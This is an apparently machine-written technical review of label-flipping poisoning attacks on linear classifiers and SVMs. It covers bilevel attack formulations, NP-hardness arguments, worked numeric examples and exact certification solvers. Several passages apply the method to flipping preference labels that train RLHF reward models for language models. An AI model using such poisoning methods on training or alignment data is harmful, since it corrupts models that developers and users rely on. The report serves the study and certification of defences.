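# Label-flipping attacks on linear classifiers: bilevel formulations, solution methods and transfer between models

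## What is a label-flipping attack, and how do labels shape a linear classifier?

A label-flipping attack corrupts a machine-learning model by changing labels in its training data. A classifier learns from labeled examples, such as emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate. The attacker switches a limited number of these labels to their opposite and leaves the examples themselves unchanged. A model trained on the altered data then makes mistakes that help the attacker. Some papers call this label contamination or adversarial label noise. It is one kind of data poisoning, which covers any attack that tampers with a training set.

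Most of the theory concerns two-class problems and linear classifiers, which separate the classes with a straight line or, in more dimensions, a flat surface. These models are simple enough that one can write down how each label affects the result. They are also still used, both on their own and as the last layer of a neural network.

### Who can change labels but not features

Labels often come from people outside the organisation that trains the model. In *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models*, Zhao, An and colleagues (2017) mention workers on crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, Netflix users, whose ratings feed its recommendations, and users of collaborative spam filters, who can mislabel the mail in their own inboxes. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022, first published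 in 2015) add PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files that asked users to confirm its classifications and learned from their answers.

Attackers have tried this in practice. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reported that advanced spammer groups regularly tried to throw off Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Gmail's defences at the time included a large linear classifier, a deep-learning classifier and a reputation system. The attacks Bursztein describes relied on volume, with no sign that the spammers worked out which messages would do the most damage if mislabelled, which is the problem that research on label flipping studies.

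Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on a newer group of labellers, who choose the better of two answers to a prompt. The developer then fits a reward model to their choices. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) study an annotator who can set the preference label at will but cannot change the prompt or the answers. They consider this arguably the most realistic threat at that stage of training. Their reward model is a linear layer on features from a language model. If those features stay fixed, fitting the reward model amounts to training a linear classifier on the difference between the two answers' features.

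A label-flipping attacker has fewer options than attackers using most other forms of poisoning, because they can only change the labels of existing points. An attacker who adds points can place them anywhere, including far from all the genuine data, and one who edits features can move existing points. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, draw the same contrast for preference data, where the attacker can reverse existing comparisons but cannot create new ones. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, point out that flips leave no strange-looking artefacts in the data. Someone who checks the labels can still detect them.

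The reverse case is a clean-label attack, in which the attacker controls examples but not their labels. The US standards agency NIST (2025) gives malware detection as an example. An attacker can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or some other outside method will determine their labels. NIST uses "label flipping" slightly more broadly than this report does, to include attacks that generate new examples with wrong labels.

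### The linear classifier and its training

Write each training example as a list of numbers x_i, its features, with a label y_i that is either +1 or −1. A linear classifier computes a score

f(x) = w·x + b

and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The weight vector w sets the direction of the boundary, and the offset b shifts it. The product m_i = y_i f(x_i), called the margin of the example, is positive when the classifier gets the example right, and it grows as the point moves further onto its correct side.

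Training means choosing w and b to minimise

C · Σ L(y_i, f(x_i)) + ½||w||²

where the sum runs over all n examples. L is a loss, a number that measures how badly the score fits the label. The second term is the regulariser, which favours short weight vectors and so discourages a boundary that bends to every individual point. The constant C sets the exchange rate between the two. With a large C the learner works hard to fit each label, including any that an attacker has flipped, and with a small C it tolerates more misfits in return for a smaller w.

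Zhao and colleagues attack three linear models that differ only in the loss. The last two columns of the table show how the loss changes for an example classified correctly with a comfortable margin of 3 when its label flips, before any retraining.

| Loss | Formula | Resulting model | Loss at m = 3 | Loss after the flip, m = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | Support vector machine (SVM) | 0 | 4 |
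| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−m)) | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Squared | (1 − m)² | Least-squares SVM | 4 | 16 |

The hinge loss is exactly zero once the margin reaches 1, so an SVM ignores points that are safely right. The logistic loss has a similar shape but never quite reaches zero. The squared loss is the odd one out, because it rises again for margins above 1 and so counts a very confident correct answer as an error. (Zhao and colleagues label it "squared hinge", but their formula is the plain squared loss.)

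The SVM papers also use kernels. A kernel is a function that gives the inner product of two points after a fixed mapping into a larger feature space, without computing the mapping itself. A linear classifier in that space can have a curved boundary in the original space. The popular radial basis function (RBF) kernel corresponds to a feature space with infinitely many dimensions.

### What each point contributes to the boundary

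There is a second way to write the trained classifier, known as the dual form, that shows where the labels go. At the minimum, the derivative of the training objective with respect to w must be zero. Working this out gives

w = Σ α_i y_i x_i, with α_i = −C · L′(m_i)

where L′ is the slope of the loss at the example's margin. The weight vector is therefore a sum of the training points, each with the sign of its label and a coefficient α_i that measures how hard that point pulls. For the hinge loss the slope is 0 above a margin of 1 and −1 below it, which leaves three cases:

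- α_i = 0. The point is on its correct side with a margin of at least 1. Removing it from the training set would leave the boundary where it is.
- α_i between 0 and C. The point sits exactly at margin 1, and its coefficient takes whatever value balances the rest.
- α_i = C. The point is too close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it (in borderline cases, exactly at margin 1). Its pull has reached the maximum, and moving it further onto the wrong side would not raise the coefficient.

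Points with α_i above zero are the support vectors that give the SVM its name.

A point far from the boundary with α_i = 0 contributes nothing to w. If its label is flipped, it lies deep on the wrong side. Unless retraining moves the boundary right past it, it becomes a support vector with the full coefficient C and pulls w in the direction that its true label would have opposed. So C also caps the coefficient that any single flipped label can have in an SVM. It does not cap how far the boundary moves in any simple way, because retraining changes the other coefficients too. In a standard SVM, other coefficients must change because the optimal offset b requires Σ α_i y_i = 0. Zhao and colleagues remove that constraint by treating b as one more weight, attached to a feature that always equals 1.

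In logistic regression, every α_i lies strictly between 0 and C, so every point has at least a little influence on the classifier, unlike in the standard SVM. In the least-squares SVM, the coefficient is proportional to 1 − m_i, which has no upper limit and is negative for points with margins above 1. A mislabelled point far from the boundary can therefore have much more influence than it could in a standard SVM.

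### Flips, budgets and attackers

To describe an attack, give each training example a flip variable z_i that equals 1 if the attacker flips its label and 0 otherwise. The label that the learner sees is

y′_i = y_i(1 − 2z_i)

which is y_i when z_i = 0 and −y_i when z_i = 1. A budget B limits the attack: Σ z_i ≤ B. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012), use a more general version in which each flip has its own cost c_i and the budget limits the total, although they set every cost to 1 in their experiments. The letters vary between papers. In that one C is the budget and γ weights the loss, while Xiao, Biggio and colleagues write L for the budget and use z for the altered label itself.

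In an availability attack, the attacker tries to lower the model's overall accuracy until its owner can no longer rely on it. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert give the example of an adversary who flags every legitimate email as spam while the defender is collecting data, so that the resulting filter may block all legitimate mail. In an integrity attack, the attacker wants chosen predictions on chosen inputs, as when a spammer cares only about getting certain messages through. Zhao and colleagues let the attacker name a set of test inputs and the label wanted for each, and the set may include inputs the attacker is neutral about. NIST notes that availability poisoning usually shows up in ordinary performance metrics because the accuracy drop is large. An integrity attack that leaves most predictions unchanged need not cause such a drop.

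Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the type of model and its settings. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues deliberately make this strong assumption to measure the worst-case damage to an SVM. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system. Zhao and colleagues call their victim model a black box, but their attacker has the complete training set and uses it to compute flips against a substitute model. In NIST's terms this would be a gray-box attack, which falls between the two. Their results may therefore not apply to outsiders such as a single crowd worker, who rarely sees the whole dataset.

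### Random noise and chosen flips

Training labels contain many mistakes even without an attacker, and a large literature deals with them. The simplest model is uniform noise, in which every label flips independently with the same probability η. Some learners still work well under this noise. For example, the least-squares solution depends linearly on the labels, and uniform noise shrinks the expected value of every label by the same factor, 1 − 2η. The expected values of w and b therefore shrink by that factor too, and the boundary they define does not move.

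The hinge loss has no such protection. In *Noise Tolerance under Risk Minimization* (2011), Manwani and Sastry give an example with three training points on a line, including negative points at 5 and 10. Without noise, minimising the hinge loss puts the boundary at about 10.4. With 30% uniform noise, the boundary moves to 8, so the point at 10 is misclassified. The logistic loss fails in the same way, according to the summary of their results in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014).

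On data more ordinary than this counterexample, SVMs tolerate random flips fairly well. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert trained SVMs on 100 artificial points and flipped 20 of the labels. Flipping 20 at random hardly changed the error rate, but flipping 20 chosen by optimisation raised the error of an SVM with an RBF kernel from 3.2% to 32.4% on one of their two patterns. They concluded that learning methods designed for random noise may underestimate what an adversary can do. This seems right, because the averaging that protects a learner from random errors doesn't protect it from errors chosen to push it in the same direction.

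Learning theory also distinguishes random from adversarial label noise. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues cite lower bounds on test error of η/(1 − η) for stochastic noise and 2η for adversarial noise, or about 11% and 20% when a tenth of the labels are wrong. The first bound cannot apply to uniform flips in general, because least squares can achieve lower error, and it probably comes from an older model in which chance selects the examples and an adversary then corrupts them. According to the survey chapter *Noise in Classification* (2020), efficient algorithms can learn near-optimal linear boundaries from clean data, but even a small amount of adversarial noise makes the problem intractable in the worst case. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) also treats annotation mistakes and budgeted adversarial flips in preference data as separate threats.

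### The line of work

By 2010, researchers had considered mislabelled email as an attack on spam filters, according to the short history in *BadLabel* (2023). The study of flips against SVMs starts with Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011). Their paper, *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, showed that an adversary who controls some training labels could subvert an SVM, and proposed correcting the kernel matrix as a defence. A year later, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert wrote the attacker's choice as a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem that contains the learner's own training problem, and gave an approximate method for SVMs. In 2017, Zhao and colleagues extended the formulation to the three losses above and to arbitrary attacker goals, and asked whether flips chosen for one model also harm others. More recent work extends the problem beyond linear models. *Exact Certification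 of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, by Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), derives certificates for wide neural networks, which are proofs that no set of flips within the budget can change a given prediction.

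## How is the choice of flips written as a bilevel problem, and why is it hard?

To choose well, a label-flipping attacker has to predict which classifier each set of flips would produce. This makes the choice a bilevel problem, in which the attacker, called the leader, chooses the flips first, and the learner, called the follower, then solves its own optimisation problem given those flips.

### The program of 2012

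Xiao, Xiao and Eckert wrote the attacker's problem down in this form. With B for the budget and C for the weight on the training loss, it reads:

maximise over z: Σ L(y, f_z(x)), summed over a test set T

where f_z minimises C · Σ L(y′_i, f(x_i)) + ½||w||², summed over the training set

with Σ c_i z_i ≤ B and every z_i equal to 0 or 1

The first line is the outer problem, in which the attacker maximises the total loss of the trained classifier f_z on correctly labelled test examples. The second line is the inner problem, which is ordinary regularised training on the flipped labels y′_i. This line makes the program bilevel, because evaluating the first line for a given z requires training a classifier. The third line is the budget, where the cost c_i could be higher for a label that a reviewer is likely to check.

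The outer objective uses the loss on the test set T. Attackers usually care about the number of mistakes, but the loss is easier to optimise. The two can differ because the hinge loss has no upper limit, so one test point far on the wrong side of the boundary can add more loss than several that are only just wrong. The program also assumes that the attacker has a test set. In their approximate method, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert dropped T and used the loss on the original training set.

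If several classifiers are equally good for the learner, the attacker's result also depends on which one the learner picks. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2025) describes two standard conventions for this case. In the optimistic version, the follower (here the learner) picks the solution that suits the leader (the attacker) best, and in the pessimistic version, the one that suits the leader least. The choice rarely matters for the classifiers discussed here because the term ½||w||² leaves only one optimal w, although a standard SVM can occasionally have a range of equally good offsets b. Zhao and colleagues remove that ambiguity too by treating b as one more weight, so that the regulariser also applies to it.

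### What should the attacker maximise?

Later papers kept the inner problem and the budget but changed the outer objective. One is *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018), which proposes an attack and a defence.

| Source | The attacker maximises | Data needed for the outer objective |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao, Xiao and Eckert | Total loss | A test set |
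| Xiao, Biggio and colleagues | Total loss plus the regulariser | The training set with its original labels |
| Paudice and colleagues | Average loss | A separate validation set |
| Zhao and colleagues | Cosine of the angle between w and a target w* | Whatever data the attacker uses to build w* |

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues start from the attacker's real goal, which is to raise the expected error on new inputs. Computing that error requires knowing the input distribution, so they replace it with the regularised loss on the training set under the original labels. This needs no extra data, but it can overstate the damage. A classifier with an RBF kernel can bend its boundary around a single flipped point. If it fits the flipped label with a margin of 1, that point has a hinge loss of 2 under its original label, even if hardly any new inputs are affected. A linear classifier with few features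 has much less room to do this. The regulariser in the outer objective is also odd, because a longer w counts as damage even though scaling up w and b by the same factor changes no prediction.

Paudice and colleagues avoid the first problem by using a validation set of 100 fresh points drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The attacker must have such a set, and with only 100 points may choose flips that work better on those points than on the population. Paudice and colleagues also give the attacker full knowledge of the training data and the learner. They call these assumptions unrealistic in practice but defend them as a worst case. Their program requires exactly p flips, whereas the others allow at most B, so the attacker must make all p flips even if fewer would do more harm.

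The papers also differ on what the worst outcome is. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert treat an error rate of 50% on a balanced test set as the worst, because the classifier is then no better than guessing. Above 50%, they say, it regains predictive power, since its owner could reverse every prediction. However, their outer objective does not cap the error at 50%. Complete reversal is worse than guessing for an owner who keeps trusting the classifier, but an owner who checks it against a few reliable labels could detect the reversal and correct for it.

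Research on certificates uses an objective closer to what an availability attacker wants, the number of changed predictions. Sabanayagam and colleagues solve one version for a single test input and another for all test inputs together. The second is the realistic one for an availability attack, because the attacker must choose one set of flips before training. The two versions can give very different results. On one citation network, with a fifth of the labels open to attack, they could not certify any prediction of any graph neural network when they treated each input separately. When the same flips had to apply to every input, more than 40% of the predictions were safe for each network they plotted.

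### Aiming at a target classifier

Zhao and colleagues let the attacker start from an objective model f*, which can be any rule that assigns a label to each input. The attacker turns f* into a linear classifier w* and then looks for flips that rotate the learned w towards w*.

For an integrity attack, the attacker takes the chosen test inputs, labels them with f*, and trains a linear classifier on them to get w*. Suppose there is just one such input x_t, with wanted label y_t. The dual form of the classifier then makes w* a multiple of y_t x_t, and the cosine between w and w* is

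y_t (w·x_t) / (||w|| ||x_t||)

This is the score at x_t, signed so that the wanted label counts as positive and divided by the lengths of the two vectors. Maximising it pushes x_t further past the boundary than the attacker needs. Nothing in the formula limits changes to other predictions. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed can add neutral inputs and define f* to assign them their ordinary labels, which moves w* back towards an ordinary classifier.

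For an availability attack, the attacker inverts every training label and trains on the result to get w*. The three losses that Zhao and colleagues use depend only on the product y_i f(x_i). Replacing every y_i by −y_i and w by −w changes neither these products nor ||w||². So if ŵ is the best weight vector for the clean labels, −ŵ is the best one for the inverted labels, and w* = −ŵ. The attacker is therefore trying to turn the classifier as far as possible from its clean direction. If w pointed exactly along −ŵ, every prediction would be reversed.

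The cosine improves on the loss-based objectives because it does not depend on the length of w, but it also does not account for where the inputs lie. Rotating w by 30 degrees changes many predictions if the data cluster near the boundary and perhaps none if there is a wide gap between the classes. A feature with a large numerical range also affects predictions more than its weight alone indicates. When f* is not linear, w* only approximates it, so the cosine is a less accurate measure of the attack's effect.

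### An example with six points

In a small example, the data have one feature, the classifier has no offset, and the training points are at 4, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −3. Each label is the sign of x, and the attacker may flip two of them. The classifier predicts the sign of w·x, so for any given x, its prediction depends only on whether w is positive or negative.

For all three losses, the training objective is convex in w and its slope at w = 0 is a negative multiple of Σ y′_i x_i, so the minimizing w has the same sign as this sum. With clean labels the sum is 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 13. Flipping the label of point i changes its term from |x_i| to −|x_i|, which reduces the sum by 2|x_i|.

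The table compares four of the possible choices. The loss column is for a least-squares classifier with C so large that the regulariser hardly matters, so w is the sum divided by 35.

| Flipped points | Σ y′_i x_i | Squared loss on the original labels | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 1.17 | 0 |
| 1 and −1 | 9 | 1.63 | 0 |
| 4 and 2 | 1 | 5.29 | 0 |
| 4 and −3 | −1 | 6.77 | 6 |

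Only one of the fifteen possible pairs, 4 and −3, makes the sum negative when flipped, which reverses every prediction. Flipping the two points nearest the boundary changes no predictions. Flipping only 4 or only −3 also changes none, because the sum stays positive, at 5 or 7 respectively.

The example also shows why attackers use a loss even when they care about mistakes. The number of mistakes is zero for fourteen pairs and six for the fifteenth, so a search that uses it can't tell that the pair 4 and 2 is nearly good enough. The cosine has the same problem here, because with one feature it can only be +1 or −1. The loss rises gradually as the sum falls, so a search can use it to tell when a pair is close.

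### Why the search is difficult

In the six-point example the attacker can flip the points with the largest |x_i|, but no such shortcut works in general. Each label is either flipped or not, so the attacker cannot improve an attack by small adjustments, and the number of possible sets of flips grows very quickly with the number of points.

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried an exhaustive search for the best 20 labels to flip among 300 training examples. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ such sets, and the search has to train a new SVM for each one. They stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. A machine that could train a billion classifiers a second would need about 200 trillion years to try them all. Their approximate method took about three seconds on a training set of that size, but they could not tell how close its result was to the optimum because they did not know the optimum.

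The effects of flips also depend on one another. In an SVM, retraining after one flip changes the coefficients of other points, so a second flip has a different effect than it would have alone. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert conclude that choosing which labels to flip based only on the current classifier is ineffective.

Some learners are simpler. In least squares, the weights are linear in the labels, so each flip shifts w by a fixed vector, whatever else the attacker flips, although the damage from several flips may still differ from the sum of their separate effects. Each flip also shifts w by a fixed vector in an SVM with a very small C. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) prove that every coefficient α_i then equals C, whatever the labels are, so w = C · Σ y′_i x_i.

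Consider such an SVM with C = 0.05, no offset and four training points:

- p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), with label +1
- q = (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), with label +1
- r = (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0), with label +1
- s, with the same features as r and label −1

The test set has six inputs, all with true label +1. Each has one feature equal to 1 and the others equal to 0, so its score is the weight of that feature. On clean data, r and s cancel, all six weights equal 0.05, and the classifier labels every test input correctly.

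The best single flip is r, which causes four errors, while p or q alone causes three. An attacker who starts with r can reach only five errors with a second flip, but flipping p and q together causes all six. *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (2019) identifies this fault in greedy search, which passes over flips that look inferior at first but would lead to a better result later.

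The outer objectives also rank the attacks in this example differently. The total hinge loss on the test inputs is 6.4 after flipping r and p, and 6.3 after flipping p and q. An attacker who maximises loss, as in the 2012 program, would therefore flip r and p, even though this causes fewer errors. The cosine with the reversed classifier is 0.70 for r and p and exactly 1 for p and q, so an attacker who maximises the cosine would choose the better attack in this case.

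### What has been proved

Many papers call the problem NP-hard. This means that a fast method for solving every instance would also give fast methods for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The statements in the label-flipping papers, however, rest on less than they suggest:

- Xiao, Xiao and Eckert cite a 1994 paper by Vicente and colleagues for the claim that even the simplest linear bilevel problem is strongly NP-hard. For a later version of their program, they note that integer programming is NP-hard in general.
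- Xiao, Biggio and colleagues call their version an NP-hard subset selection problem, without a proof or a citation.
- Paudice and colleagues call theirs intractable because it requires a search through all subsets. That describes one way of solving it, and does not rule out a faster one.
- Sabanayagam and colleagues convert the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, which has some whole-number variables, and point out that solving such programs is NP-hard.

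Zhao and colleagues are more careful and say only that their program is "generally hard to solve".

The hardness results for bilevel programs are sound, but they do not prove that label flipping is hard, because a broad class of problems can be hard while many problems in it are easy. Sugishita and Carvalho credit Jeroslow with the first proof that linear bilevel programs are NP-hard, and Vicente and colleagues with a result about recognising local optima. They themselves prove that the problem remains NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP) when the leader controls a single variable. To prove that label flipping is hard, one has to show that a known hard problem can be rewritten as a label-flipping problem. Rewriting label flipping as a bilevel or integer program does not show this.

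Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024) prove in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* that bilevel programs built from polynomials are hard for a class one level above NP. Label flipping against an SVM is very unlikely to be that hard. Given a proposed set of flips, anyone can train the SVM in polynomial time and measure the damage, so the question "can B flips do this much damage?" is in NP.

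*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a direct proof that a related problem is NP-complete. The problem is to find the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and also gives one test point the label the attacker wants. The proof is a reduction from vertex cover, which asks for a small set of vertices that touches every edge of a graph. Each vertex becomes a training point labelled negative, and each edge becomes one labelled positive. For the test point to be classified as negative, every edge point that keeps its label needs a flipped vertex point at one of its ends. The minimum number of flips therefore equals the size of the smallest vertex cover.

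The printed argument works only for classifiers without an offset b. With every weight equal to 1 and b = −1.5, a linear classifier fits all the original labels and already makes the test point negative, so no flips are needed. An easy fix is to add more all-zero points with positive labels than there are vertices. These points force b to be non-negative unless the attacker flips them, which takes more flips than flipping every vertex point.

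A more important limit is that Gupta and colleagues do not model regularised training. Their learner has to fit the flipped labels exactly. In the six-point example, a classifier without an offset must have a negative w to classify a new point at x = 5 as negative. A negative w also reverses the predictions for all six training points, so the attack takes six flips under their definition. Two flips are enough against a regularised learner, because it can misfit some of the labels.

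Yang and colleagues' study of preference data comes closer to regularised training. They show that under the logistic loss, flipping a label changes the gradient of the training objective by a fixed vector, C y_i x_i in the notation used here, whatever the weights. To make training produce a chosen w, the attacker needs flips whose vectors add up to minus the clean gradient at that w. They state that deciding whether such a set of flips exists, exactly or within a tolerance, is NP-hard in general. The reason is easiest to see for least squares with one feature and no offset, where w = 0 exactly when Σ y′_i x_i = 0. An attacker who wants w = 0 therefore has to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is an NP-complete problem. But few attackers need an exact weight vector, so this result does not establish how hard it is to cause errors.

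The four-point example does lead to a proof of hardness for a regularised SVM, if the attacker wants to maximise the number of test errors. The proof uses set cover, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether B of the available sets together contain every element of a list. Each set becomes a training point with label +1 and one feature per element, which equals 1 if the set contains that element and 0 otherwise. One extra training point has label −1, and each of its features is one less than the number of sets containing that element. With a small C and no offset, all the clean weights are equal and positive. As before, there is one test input for each element. Flipping a set's point reverses the predictions for all the elements in that set, and flipping the extra point only helps the defender. So B flips can reverse every prediction exactly when B sets cover the whole list.

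This is a worst-case result, and ordinary datasets may be easier. It also depends on the outer objective. With the same SVM and a C small enough to keep every test score below 1 in absolute value, each flip adds a fixed amount to the total hinge loss, so the attacker only has to sort the flips by that amount and take the top B. Mohgaonkar and colleagues show that sorting is also enough when the attacker targets a single test input. The attacker flips the labels that contribute most to the current prediction until it changes.

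## When can the best flips be computed exactly?

Choosing the best flips is hard in the worst case, but some versions of the problem can be solved exactly and quickly. Which versions these are depends largely on the learner's loss, because the loss determines how the trained classifier changes when labels change.

### Squared loss: sorting is enough for one test input

With labels of +1 and −1, the squared loss (1 − m)² equals (y − f(x))², so training a least-squares SVM is the same as ridge regression on the labels. Setting the gradient of the training objective to zero gives

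w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy′, with λ = 1/(2C)

where X has the training points as its rows, y′ lists the labels after the flips, and I is the identity matrix. As before, an offset counts as one more weight. Because the weights are linear in the labels, so is the score of a test input x_t:

f(x_t) = Σ y′_i h_i, with h_i = x_t · (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ x_i

The numbers h_i depend on the features and on λ but not on the labels, so the attacker can compute them all before choosing any flips, without retraining the classifier.

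Suppose the clean score S is positive. (If it is negative, reverse all the signs.) Label i contributes y_i h_i to S, and flipping it lowers the score by 2y_i h_i, whatever else the attacker flips. The prediction changes once the flipped contributions add up to more than S/2. The attacker therefore flips labels in decreasing order of contribution until the total passes S/2. No other set of the same size has a larger total, so this uses the fewest flips.

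Mohgaonkar and colleagues use the same method for kernel regression, where the h_i form the vector (K + λI)⁻¹k_t. K holds the kernel values between training points, and k_t holds those between the training points and the test input. K has a row and a column for every training point, so the method needs a lot of computation on large datasets. When they certified a single model trained on all the data, they used kernel regression only to tell the handwritten digits 1 and 7 apart. A linear classifier avoids this problem because XᵀX has only one row and one column per feature.

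In the six-point example, with no offset and λ = 1, the weight is w = Σ y′_i x_i / 36, which is 13/36 on clean labels. For a test input at x = 5, the points at 4, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −3 contribute 20, 10, 5, 5, 10 and 15 thirty-sixths to the score, for a total of 65/36. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so to change the prediction the attacker must flip points that together contribute more than 32.5 thirty-sixths. The largest single contribution is 20, so the prediction is certified for a budget of one flip. Flipping the points at 4 and −3, which together contribute 35, takes w to −1/36 and the score to −5/36.

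With one feature and no offset, the ranking of the training points is the same for every test input, but with an offset it can differ between inputs. The table gives the contributions to the predictions at 5 and −5 for the same six points and λ = 1, in units of 1/251.

| Training point | Contribution at x = 5 | Contribution at x = −5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 167 | 103 |
| 2 | 99 | 31 |
| 1 | 65 | −5 |
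| −1 | 3 | 77 |
| −2 | 37 | 113 |
| −3 | 71 | 149 |
| Total | 442 | 468 |
| Flips must exceed | 221 | 234 |

An attacker who sorts the column for x = 5 flips 4 and 2, and one who sorts the column for x = −5 flips −3 and −2. Neither pair changes the prediction for the other input. Only the pair 4 and −3 changes both predictions, with totals of 238 and 252, and it is not the best pair for either input.

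Here the attacker can check all fifteen pairs. With many test inputs and a larger budget, the problem resembles set cover, and the hardness proof given earlier for an SVM with a small C carries over. When λ is very large, the least-squares weights are almost proportional to Σ y′_i x_i, as they are in that SVM. The sums in the proof are odd whole numbers and so never zero, so the two models' test predictions have the same signs once λ is large enough. Maximising the number of test errors is therefore NP-hard for the squared loss too, even though training has a closed-form solution. An attacker who only wants to lower the sum of the test margins can still find the best flips by sorting, because that sum is linear in the labels.

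### Hinge loss: turning two problems into one

An SVM has no such formula, because the labels determine which points are support vectors. Sabanayagam and colleagues' method, LabelCert, still solves the problem exactly by rewriting the attacker's and learner's problems as a single mixed-integer linear program, which standard solvers can handle. They developed it for very wide neural networks, which behave like SVMs with a particular kernel. That equivalence is exact only for infinite width, but a linear SVM without an offset doesn't need it, because the program applies directly with K_ij = x_i · x_j.

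The rewriting begins by replacing the instruction "train the SVM" with conditions that hold exactly when the SVM has been trained. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard optimality conditions for a problem with constraints. For each training point they are

m_i − 1 = u_i − v_i, with u_i ≥ 0, v_i ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ α_i ≤ C

u_i α_i = 0 and v_i (C − α_i) = 0

where m_i = y′_i Σ_j α_j y′_j K_ij is the margin. The variable u_i is the amount by which the margin exceeds 1, and v_i is the amount by which it falls short, which is also the point's hinge loss. The second line sums up the three cases for α_i given earlier.

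This replacement is exact because the training problem is convex and always has a set of coefficients strictly inside its constraints, such as α_i = C/2 for every training point. Several sets of coefficients may satisfy the conditions, but they all give the same predictions.

The next table shows the variables in the six-point example with C = 1 and no offset, before and after the attacker flips 4 and −3. The weight goes from 1 to −0.25. All the shortfalls are zero before the attack, and all the surpluses are zero after it.

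| Training point | α, clean | Surplus u, clean | α, after flips | Shortfall v, after flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| −3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

The clean classifier depends only on the points at 1 and −1, but flipping those two would reduce w only to 0.5 and change no predictions. The damage comes from flipping the two points with the largest surpluses, which have no influence on the clean classifier. To find them, a method has to account for retraining, as the KKT conditions do.

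The conditions still contain products of unknowns, such as α_i y′_i, which a linear program does not allow. Since y′_i can only be +1 or −1, Sabanayagam and colleagues can replace the product by a new variable q_i and four inequalities:

−α_i ≤ q_i ≤ α_i

α_i − C(1 − y′_i) ≤ q_i ≤ C(1 + y′_i) − α_i

If y′_i = 1, the inequalities force q_i to equal α_i, and if y′_i = −1, they force it to equal −α_i. The margin also contains a product y′_i q_j for every pair of points. Replacing each of these products with a new variable in the same way adds 90,000 variables when there are 300 labels.

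The conditions u_i α_i = 0 and v_i (C − α_i) = 0 are also products, but in these both factors are continuous. The first one requires at least one of u_i and α_i to be zero. A yes-or-no variable s_i can express this:

u_i ≤ M_i s_i and α_i ≤ C(1 − s_i)

If s_i = 1, then α_i must be zero and u_i can be anything up to M_i. If s_i = 0, then u_i must be zero. A similar variable handles v_i. This is called a big-M constraint. M_i must be large enough not to exclude any genuine solution, but making it larger than necessary tends to slow the solver down.

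In most bilevel problems, a safe value of M_i is very hard to find. Here the bounds on labels and coefficients also bound the scores, so C Σ_j |K_ij| − 1 is large enough for u_i, and C Σ_j |K_ij| + 1 is large enough for v_i. Sabanayagam and colleagues call these the tightest possible values, but their argument lets the coefficients vary more freely than training does. In the six-point example with C = 1, the formula gives 51 for the point at 4, although its surplus can't exceed 3 under any labels. Smaller constants might let solvers handle somewhat larger problems.

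The last step is to add the budget and an objective. For one test input, the solver minimises the score, with its sign chosen so that the clean prediction is positive. If the minimum is above zero, no set of flips within the budget changes the prediction, and the result is a certificate. Otherwise, the solution contains an attack, a set of flips that changes the prediction or at least brings the score to zero, which Sabanayagam and colleagues count as a change.

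### How far exact solvers reach

The program has three yes-or-no variables for every training label, and in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Sabanayagam and colleagues used only 10 or 20 labels per class. For a single test input in a two-class problem, the solver took seconds to minutes. Mohgaonkar and colleagues, two of whom led the earlier work, put the practical limit at a few hundred training points.

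The collective version for a whole test set adds a binary variable for each test input, equal to 1 if that input's prediction changes, and maximises the sum of these variables. For 50 test inputs on one citation network, the solver took 4.2 hours on average and occasionally as long as three days.

For the smallest of these problems, enumeration might have been quicker. Sabanayagam and colleagues call it infeasible beyond one or two flips, but with 20 labels there are only 6,196 ways to flip at most four, and about a million labellings in all. If training an SVM on 20 points takes a millisecond, trying every labelling takes less than 20 minutes, and each trained classifier gives predictions for the whole test set. The program becomes worthwhile with more labels, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten labels to flip out of 100.

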